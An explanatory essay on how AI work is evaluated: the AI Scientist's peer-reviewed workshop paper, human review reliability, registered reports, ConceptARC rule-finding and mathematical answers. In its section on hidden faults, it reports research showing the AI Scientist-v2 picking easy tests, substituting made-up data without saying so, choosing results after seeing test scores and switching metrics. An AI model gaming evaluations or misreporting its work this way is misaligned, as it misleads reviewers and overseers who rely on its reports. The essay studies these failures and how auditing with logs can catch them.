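Like METR's maintainers, peer reviewers judge a finished product, usually without any record of how its author made it. The AI Scientist is an AI system that does machine-learning research and writes papers about it. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted papers the system had written to peer review, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

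### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes how the AI Scientist works. The system relies on existing language models for every step.

1. Idea: given a broad topic, a language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.
2. Literature search: the system searches Semantic Scholar, an online database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
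3. Code: it writes a program for the experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the system keeps the error message and may try to repair the code.
4. Experiments: once it has a working prototype, it adjusts the settings, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see what each one contributes. It tries several versions at each stage, and a language model picks the best one to develop further.
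5. Paper: it writes up its notes and graphs, adds citations, and uses a model that can read images to check the figures.
6. Review: a program called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

A run takes from a few hours to a little over 15 hours. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, put the cost at about $140 per paper.

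### The workshop trial

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, also hosts smaller workshops with lower standards for acceptance. One of the 2025 workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about ideas that had failed. Its organisers and the ICLR leadership agreed to let the researchers submit three papers by the AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

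One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. The researchers withdrew all three, as they had agreed to do whatever the outcome, because scientists had not yet settled whether to publish AI-generated papers. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper. However, Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers skipped the final stage of review, which could still have led to a rejection.

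Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed about 40 ideas and the researchers picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly carried out the idea, so they had looked at process evidence before the reviewers saw anything. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and did not measure how often it would.

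The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference that year. At a 70% acceptance rate, one success in three is not impressive. Suppose that a typical author's papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance and a weak author's papers each have a 30% chance. The probability that exactly one of three papers gets in is

3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 19% for the typical author, and

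3 × 0.3 × 0.7² ≈ 44% for the weak one.

The full result is therefore better evidence of a weak author than of a typical one. It does show that an AI system can write an acceptable workshop paper, which is what the researchers set out to test.

### Flaws in the accepted paper

The paper was about neural networks that read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes in a network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty was supposed to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it made little difference and sometimes made the results worse.

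Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper themselves and listed its faults, some of which were visible on the page. The paper cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM, a well-known type of network, instead of the 1997 paper by its inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. One caption misdescribed a graph. Another graph showed one network clearly outperforming a second that the text described as no worse.

The description of the method was also misleading. The penalty applied to the network's representation of each input symbol, but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory of the whole expression. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it as a penalty on the hidden state, and was "confident but not absolutely certain" of the assessment. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely not understood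 central parts of the paper.

The most serious fault was in the code. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set, from which the network learned, and the test set, which was supposed to contain new expressions. Suppose that 57% of test questions had appeared in training, and that a network remembered all of those and solved 40% of the new ones. Its score would be

0.57 + 0.43 × 0.40 ≈ 74%.

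If the penalty raised the model's success on new expressions from 40% to 50%, the score would rise by only about four points, to about 79%. A rise that small could easily be mistaken for noise, so the overlap casts doubt on the paper's main conclusion that the penalty does not help.

The reviewers also could not see the system's original proposal, which included tests on translation and geography questions, as well as comparisons with rival methods. The finished paper covered only invented arithmetic problems. Reviewers asked for a wider range of tasks, which the proposal had already contained.

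A better outcome test could have exposed the overlap without anyone reading the code. The trained networks would probably have scored lower on freshly generated expressions. Stricter reviewers at the main conference might have rejected the paper for its narrow experiments, but they would have had only the same four pages from which to detect the overlap.

### What the authors claim

Lu and colleagues call the result a milestone that "demonstrates the growing capacity of AI for scientific reasoning". They also report that their own review found none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, and they list common failures such as underdeveloped ideas, incorrect code and invented citations. Clune told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great".

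The trial can't fully support the claim about scientific reasoning, because the reviewers judged whether a short paper would interest a workshop. Records of the system's experiments would be much better evidence of how it reasoned, and the researchers have published its code.

Lu and colleagues also claim that their Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. On ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, it scored 66%. The human figure, also 66%, comes from an experiment in which two committees at another conference, NeurIPS, judged the same papers.

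| | Accepts papers that others accepted | Rejects papers that others rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer matches human reviewers on average, but it makes the opposite kind of error. It would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, while one human committee accepted only 17% of those that the other rejected. Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to show that papers improve as the underlying language models do. A lenient reviewer can still rank papers in the right order, so the trend may well be real. But the Automated Reviewer reads only the finished paper, so a system could raise its scores by writing better without running better experiments.

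### Later systems and stricter review

The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, in 2025. Its review was much stricter than the workshop's, but Zochi had more human help. People checked its work at three points before letting it continue, and they corresponded with the reviewers. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) stated in July 2026 that no AI-generated paper had yet passed review at a main conference, which is correct only if the human help disqualifies Zochi.

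Other researchers have evaluated newer systems outside the conferences. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 expert reviews of 140 papers from an automated system that wrote papers on a large scale, and describes the papers as reviewable and occasionally strong. The experts were markedly stricter than an AI reviewer that graded the same system. That AI reviewer gave three public papers by the AI Scientist-v2, presumably the workshop submissions, an average of 2.40. None reached 6, although human reviewers had given one of the workshop papers 6.33. In *MLReplicate* (2026), AI reviewers assessed 37 papers from several autonomous systems, and no system averaged more than 2 out of 4.

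The Taiwanese news report *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes how Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at IEEE Spectrum, tried two AI-written papers on the journal IEEE Access with its editor's consent. Neither paper reached the reviewers. Skuse wrote the first with free chatbots, and it described an experiment that nobody had done. One screening tool flagged 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24. FARS wrote the second paper after running computations. It had no invented references, but the editor said the journal would reject it for citing too many papers that had not been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels in its graphs, which the tools had missed.

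The first paper failed because of its references. A more careful forger could have cited real papers, and the screening tools did not check whether the experiment had taken place. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists papers submitted to ICLR 2027 in which reported figures are labelled "simulated placeholder results" or accompanied by instructions to replace them before submission. Shah warns that this wording does not prove that AI wrote the papers or that anyone meant to deceive.

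### Faults that the paper does not reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in two systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. They ran the systems with language models that are now old. For example, the coding model for the AI Scientist-v2 was OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could rely on memorized published results. Each question was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles" determined whether the row was acceptable. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the answers and write a paper about it. The researchers then checked for four kinds of fault.

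The first was choosing easy tests. The researchers offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to pick four. When the AI Scientist-v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

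To find out whether the systems trained on test answers, Luo and colleagues secretly changed 20% or 30% of those answers at random. A method that didn't train on them could then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than training on the test answers, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the scores, but the researchers knew they were suspicious because they had set the limit themselves.

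They also looked for misuse of metrics, the formulas that turn results into a score. They gave the systems two equally good metrics and altered the test data so that one would give a better score. Neither system deliberately reported only that one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which metric the instructions mentioned first, and the AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported a different metric altogether.

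The clearest fault was selecting results after seeing them. Someone who guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions will get 50 right on average, but the best of 20 such attempts will get about 59. A paper that reports only the best attempt makes guessing look like a modest success, so researchers are supposed to choose their method before they look at the test results.

Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst by their results in training. In the normal condition, the test results followed the same order, and the AI Scientist-v2 chose the top version 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. When the researchers reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged, it chose the top version 31.5% of the time and the bottom one 49%. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the bottom version in 10% of trials instead of 1%.

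The researchers then measured how well an auditor, the 2025 language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. They assembled 200 projects for each kind of fault, half with the fault and half without. The model judged every project once from the paper alone and once with the code and action logs as well.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
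| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct verdicts, training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts, selecting results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. It was only 1.06 times as likely to flag a faulty project as a sound one (47.0 / 44.3). With the logs and code, the ratio rose to 2.6. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI systems.

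This is good evidence that process records help, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Neither system trained on test data without intervention, so the researchers planted that fault by editing the code and logs. The paper may then have contained no trace of it, in which case an auditor given only the paper would almost certainly miss it. A human expert might also notice things in a paper that this model missed. An auditor that wrongly flags 30% of sound projects would also be a nuisance in practice, because if one project in ten had a fault, only about 23% of the alarms would be correct.

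### How many errors human reviewers find

Sara Schroter and colleagues tested human reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers describing medical trials, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers did not know where the errors were, and some received training after the first paper.

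Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training made only a slight difference. They most often noticed the error of assigning patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Journals usually use more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers had a 29% chance of noticing any given error, and they noticed errors independently, all three would miss it 0.71³ ≈ 36% of the time, so together they would find nearly six of the nine errors on average. The real number is probably lower, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to notice tend to be hard for the others too. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in the failures of independently written programs.

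A careful reader could have found all of these errors in the text, so Schroter's study shows that reviewers miss much of what a paper contains. Luo's auditor shows a separate problem, that papers omit much of what happened in the research.

AI reviewers may reduce the first weakness. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers that went to full review. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a paper can change its AI review score even if the content stays the same. If authors start writing for such a reviewer, its scores will become less informative, an example of Goodhart's law.

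### How far reviewers agree

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Neither committee knew which papers both were judging. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%.

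Because most papers are rejected, a disagreement rate of 26% meant that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The organisers of the 2021 conference, which was several times larger, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often other scientists had cited the 2014 papers. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not predict citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel is harsher in *Throwback Thursday*, where he writes that an acceptance increasingly means "this paper is not awful, and the authors got lucky".

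Reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken, since two competent people can agree that a result is correct but differ about whether it is interesting, and a conference with limited space has to choose. Agreement doesn't guarantee that reviewers are right either, because both committees would have missed an overlap that only the code revealed. The experiments show that a single acceptance is a noisy measurement. The AI Scientist had one acceptance, by three reviewers, at a workshop that rejected fewer than a third of its submissions.

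### What peer review is for

Peer review helps editors decide what to publish and helps authors improve their work. Many people expect more of it. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes it as what makes published science trustworthy, but also notes that early-career researchers do much of the work unpaid. AAAI received almost 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and volunteers with that workload cannot repeat every experiment.

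In its *Acceptance Criteria*, the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) asks reviewers whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could follow them. A reviewer can answer yes to both questions without judging whether the author understands the subject, and few defenders of peer review would say that it certifies the author's understanding.

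Reviewers also assume that the author did the work as described. This is usually reasonable, because fraud can end a career and other scientists may test the result after publication by trying to build on it. Some work, such as mathematics, depends less on trust because readers can check the proof itself.

An accepted paper nevertheless used to be fair evidence that its author understood the subject. A competent paper took months of work, and few people could produce one without learning something about the topic. In terms of Bayes' rule, authors without understanding had a low pass rate because most of them never submitted a paper. Now that a system can write a passable paper in 15 hours for $140, acceptance is much weaker evidence that the named author understands the subject. Universities still use acceptances to decide whom to admit and hire, although reviewers were never checking the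 author's understanding.

An editor can check an author's understanding by asking questions. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study of hidden faults, is one of TMLR's editors-in-chief. In August 2026 Shah picked ten submissions that were heading for rejection without full review and invited their authors to talk. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) gives the details. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, which left seven. Shah asked them basic questions, such as what a symbol meant, and technical ones about their proofs and experiments. For three papers, the authors could not answer even the basic questions. TMLR reports that most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

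These papers already looked bad, so the result does not show how common the problem is among submissions in general, let alone among accepted papers. Nerves or poor English could also make an author seem ignorant. But the interviews provided evidence that reading the papers could not. A sound paper may still be worth publishing even if its author cannot explain it, because readers need the result to be true, but it is a poor reason to hire that author.

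### Registered reports

In a registered report, authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis for peer review before they collect any data. The psychologist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal Cortex in 2013, and hundreds of journals have since adopted it. Reviewers can ask for changes to the plan before the study begins. If the editors approve it, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check that the authors did so and that the conclusions fit the data. Authors may add unplanned analyses but must label them as such.

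The format removes much of the incentive to select results afterwards, since a negative result will get published too. It also gives reviewers a dated record of what the authors intended, which is a form of process evidence. With that record, the AI Scientist's reviewers would have seen that it had planned to test translation but tested only arithmetic.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that stated a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

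One explanation is that ordinary papers leave out failures. Journals may reject negative results, authors may not submit them, and some authors try different analyses until one gives a positive result. Another explanation is that the two groups tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a negative result, for example when they repeat a study they doubt. More than half of the 71 registered reports were replications. But even among the non-replications, only half supported their first hypothesis.

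A calculation helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that a share h of the hypotheses are true. A study's power is the probability that it detects a true effect, and by convention 5% of studies of a false hypothesis give a positive result by chance. If journals published everything, the share of positive results would be

power × h + 0.05 × (1 − h).

With a power of 80%, which many psychology studies do not reach, the share of positive results could never exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96%, researchers would need a power of at least 96% and hypotheses that were almost always true. A difference in hypotheses could explain why the registered reports had so few positive results, but not why the ordinary papers had so many. Selective reporting is almost certainly a large part of the reason the ordinary papers had so many. For the registered reports, it is quite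 plausible that about half of the hypotheses were true, and with 80% power the same formula then gives 44%. Researchers who choose the format may also be more careful than others, so switching every journal to it might not produce the same figure.

Registered reports still depend on trust. Reviewers who approve a plan cannot tell whether the authors have already collected the data, and those who read the final paper cannot tell whether the authors invented the data or whether the code does what the plan describes. The plan for the arithmetic study could have promised separate training and test sets, and nobody would have noticed the overlap without checking the data. The format also suits exploratory research poorly, because the researcher does not yet know what to look for. It does not test understanding either, since an author could submit a plan that another person or a language model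 wrote.

A computer experiment that takes a few hours is easy to run first and pretend to plan afterwards, which would be hard to do with a three-year drug trial. An author with an AI system could run 20 studies, pick the one that worked and submit its plan as if the study had not been run. An editor could prevent this by keeping the test data secret until the plan was final.

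## ConceptARC: correct answers from unintended rules

Shah's interviews with TMLR authors revealed ignorance that was not apparent from their papers. In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute took a similar approach with AI models, asking them to solve puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. For some correct answers, the models gave rules that the puzzles' designers had not intended.

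### How the puzzles work

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, the rule extends a diagonal line from an object to the edge of the grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

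Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as what an object is or which of two small numbers is larger. He proposed them as a measure of humanlike general intelligence. In 2024 an early version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% on one set of ARC puzzles. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) had already pointed out that solving one puzzle about counting does not show that a solver can count, because some other method may work for that puzzle. They wrote a new set of easier puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 tasks in all. They thought a solver who got most of the puzzles for a concept right would probably have a rich understanding of it. They were therefore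 trying to improve an outcome test by testing each concept with several puzzles.

### Four rules for one puzzle

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released that year, on ConceptARC. In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. The digits were only labels, so their numerical values had no meaning.

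In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid of several. The researchers compared each stated rule with the designers' rule.

| Solver | Stated rule | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
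| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule fitted all the demonstrations by coincidence, while o3's did not fit them all. Gemini's rule produced a wrong answer on the test grid, so an ordinary outcome test would have caught it.

In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colour numbers that appear least often, put them in ascending order and choose the second. In the row 2, 5, 7, for example, each number appears once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row were 2, 7, 5, Claude's rule would still give 5, but the right answer would be 7. On the actual test grid, both rules gave the same answer, so Claude got it right, as did Gemini with a very similar rule.

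### How often the grid and the rule disagreed

With text input and permission to run Python code, o3 produced the right grid in 75.6% of tasks, slightly more than the 73% people got right on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

When the models received pictures instead of digits, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, the reverse of the pattern with digits. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks and produced the right grid in 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

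Combining the published percentages gives the full picture for o3:

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid, intended rule | 55% | 20% |
| Right grid, other rule | 21% | 9% |
| Wrong grid, intended rule | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong grid, other rule or none that was clear | 22% | 51% |

A correct grid was about equally good evidence in both formats that o3 had found the intended rule, since o3 stated that rule for 73% of its correct grids with text and 70% with images. With images, a wrong grid was weaker evidence that o3 had missed the rule. The model had found the intended rule in 28% of the tasks it got wrong with images, compared with only 9% with text.

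### How far to trust the stated rules

Sorting the rules took human judgement, so four annotators independently classified 192 rules to test its consistency. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is high enough to support a 20-point gap between o3 and people, but not small differences between models.

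A model may also state a rule it did not use. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule that came with it, and found that it did in over 90% of cases for every model. This check is most useful when the grid is wrong. If the intended rule and the unintended one both produce the right grid, it is impossible to tell from the grid which one the model used.

When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed between runs, so the 27% describes an overall tendency rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

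The human data have larger gaps. The 2023 study asked people for a rule only after they had solved a task, so it did not record the rules behind their wrong grids. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those, the human share of unintended or incorrect rules is about 9%. If none of the unclassified rules had captured the intended idea, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, since someone can see a pattern and describe it badly, but the true difference between people and o3 could be well below 20 points.

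People also saw pictures, not digits, so they had no colour numbers to use as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might have used the same shortcuts. They reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as proof of humanlike reasoning, and they dispute that inference.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a general explanation of why a test that works for people may fail for AI. An exam can include only a few questions, but these can be enough for people, who misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one well-chosen question is enough to reveal it.

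They put this in mathematical terms. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

No person can answer all the questions in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. But a model's interpretation might fall outside H, matching f* on all of S and differing elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend. They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

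That condition is stricter than necessary. A test would also work for models with strange misunderstandings if each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in S. But to choose the questions, a designer needs to know the likely misunderstandings, as the designers of the Force Concept Inventory did. Someone who designs a puzzle for humans has no reason to guard against a solver that sorts colours by number.

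To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

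The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for judging whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. The first rate is scaled so that 1 means no better than tossing a coin, so 0.55 means about 28% of answers were wrong. The other two are unscaled error rates of 40%.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study never gave its tasks to people. It also objects that the scaling makes the rates look worse, but it halves all three rates, although the paper describes doubling only the first.

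The objection about people is a good one. Mazur's students at Harvard could solve the equations for a circuit without knowing what would happen to the bulbs, so real exams are not keystone sets even for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* counts it as a bias to hold models to standards that people would not meet. Without human results, the study can't show that the gap between defining and using a concept is peculiar to AI. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because questions that catch common human mistakes may miss other kinds of mistakes.

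### Different or worse?

An unintended rule may reflect a different understanding rather than a poorer one. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method lacks generality because it differs from the human one. A few demonstrations always fit many rules, and the designers' preference for one does not make it the true one. Beger and colleagues partly agree, since they describe such rules as mismatched with the intended ones rather than mistaken.

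Some unintended rules meet Millière and Rathkopf's criterion that a method be general, and others don't. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. A person would probably call that area "outside", but the rule is close to a definition of the word and should work for shapes of many sizes.

Claude's rule for a puzzle about overlapping shapes was much less general. The task was to find the shape at the bottom of the stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when other shapes cover much of the bottom one. It would have given the right answer on all the puzzle's test grids, but it could fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible. The rules that use colour numbers are even less general, because they can fail if the colours change.

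The 27% for o3 therefore includes both good rules stated in unfamiliar terms and real shortcuts. About 6% of its correct grids came with rules that did not fit the demonstrations. If the stated rules are the ones o3 used, between 6% and 27% of its correct grids rested on a poor rule.

Given images, o3 often found the rule but failed to read or reproduce the picture accurately, which supports Millière and Rathkopf's criticism of how researchers interpret failures.

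### Tests that could decide

Once a model has stated its rule, an examiner can choose new grids where that rule and the intended one give different answers. For the puzzle about the middle colour, she would use rows where the middle colour does not have the middle number. If the model still chooses by number, it was using the shortcut.

That would still not show whether the model could have found the better rule, because the demonstrations allowed both. To test this, she should also recolour each demonstration at random. In a row of three different colours, the middle number is then in the middle one time in three, so the shortcut would fit all three demonstrations only about once in 27 attempts. A model that now solves the puzzle has the concept and was using an easier rule before, but one that fails, or finds another pattern in the numbers, probably lacks it. The test is fair to nonhuman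 methods because it requires only that the answer not depend on arbitrary labels.

Beger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model. They replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as & and #. The model's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The drop suggests that the model relied partly on the digits, but the symbols may also have been harder to process. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute about letter puzzles. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and one group concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Another group replied that the new version required counting, which the models did badly. Recolouring avoids this problem because the puzzles still use ordinary digits.

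More test grids per puzzle also expose unreliable rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, published in November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model they tested, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so little more than a third of its correct grids came from puzzles it solved completely. Some failures may be slips in copying out a large grid rather than faulty rules. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

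Mondorf and colleagues trained a small image model on the puzzles from scratch. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases when given three examples of each puzzle and in 58% when given 24, presumably because a partial rule is less likely to fit 24 examples than three.

They also examined the models' internal states, which give more direct evidence of method. They checked whether two puzzles of the same type produced more similar internal states than two puzzles of different types. In one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, this was true in 73% of comparisons when puzzles were grouped by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, and in about 65% when they were grouped by ConceptARC's concepts. Chance would give 50%. This suggests that the model groups puzzles in a general way that differs from the designers' grouping, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this grouping to find its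 answers.

Another approach is to test whether a model can use the same rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models from early 2026 five tests on each of 400 public ARC puzzles: write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from faulty ones, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models had produced the right grid for 63 to 89% of the puzzles, but they passed all five tests on 21 to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%.

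Part of the drop occurs because a solver has to pass every test. A solver with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, modestly more than the 20.2% for repeating one test five times. Requiring a model to pass all five tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often.

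PotARCin scores only finished answers, so it is still an outcome test. It has no proper human comparison. A model asked to tell valid pairs from faulty ones can also fail because it uses a different rule that fits the demonstrations equally well.

### Newer models and ARC-AGI-3

Scores on the latest ARC test have risen too fast for these studies to cover. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026.

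By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model can carry forward from one request to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes, while in the other an adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. The 62.7% score therefore understated the model's competence because the setup restricted its memory.

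With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This makes a lucky shortcut less plausible than in ConceptARC, because a player with a wrong rule usually wastes moves. ARC Prize still does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

Astra also left some process evidence in its notes, which recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it made up while playing. ARC Prize published examples of these notes but did not sort their rules into intended and unintended ones.

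## Mathematics: final answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

Researchers had to ask o3 for its rules to find out how it had solved the ConceptARC puzzles. But a mathematical solution often includes its reasoning, so an examiner can grade only the final answer, read the whole argument, or have a computer check every step.

In 2022 a language model reached the right answer through a false step on this problem: Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12.

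An examiner who checked only the final answer against a key would give this full marks, but one who read the working would reject the second step, because a day does not contain two days.

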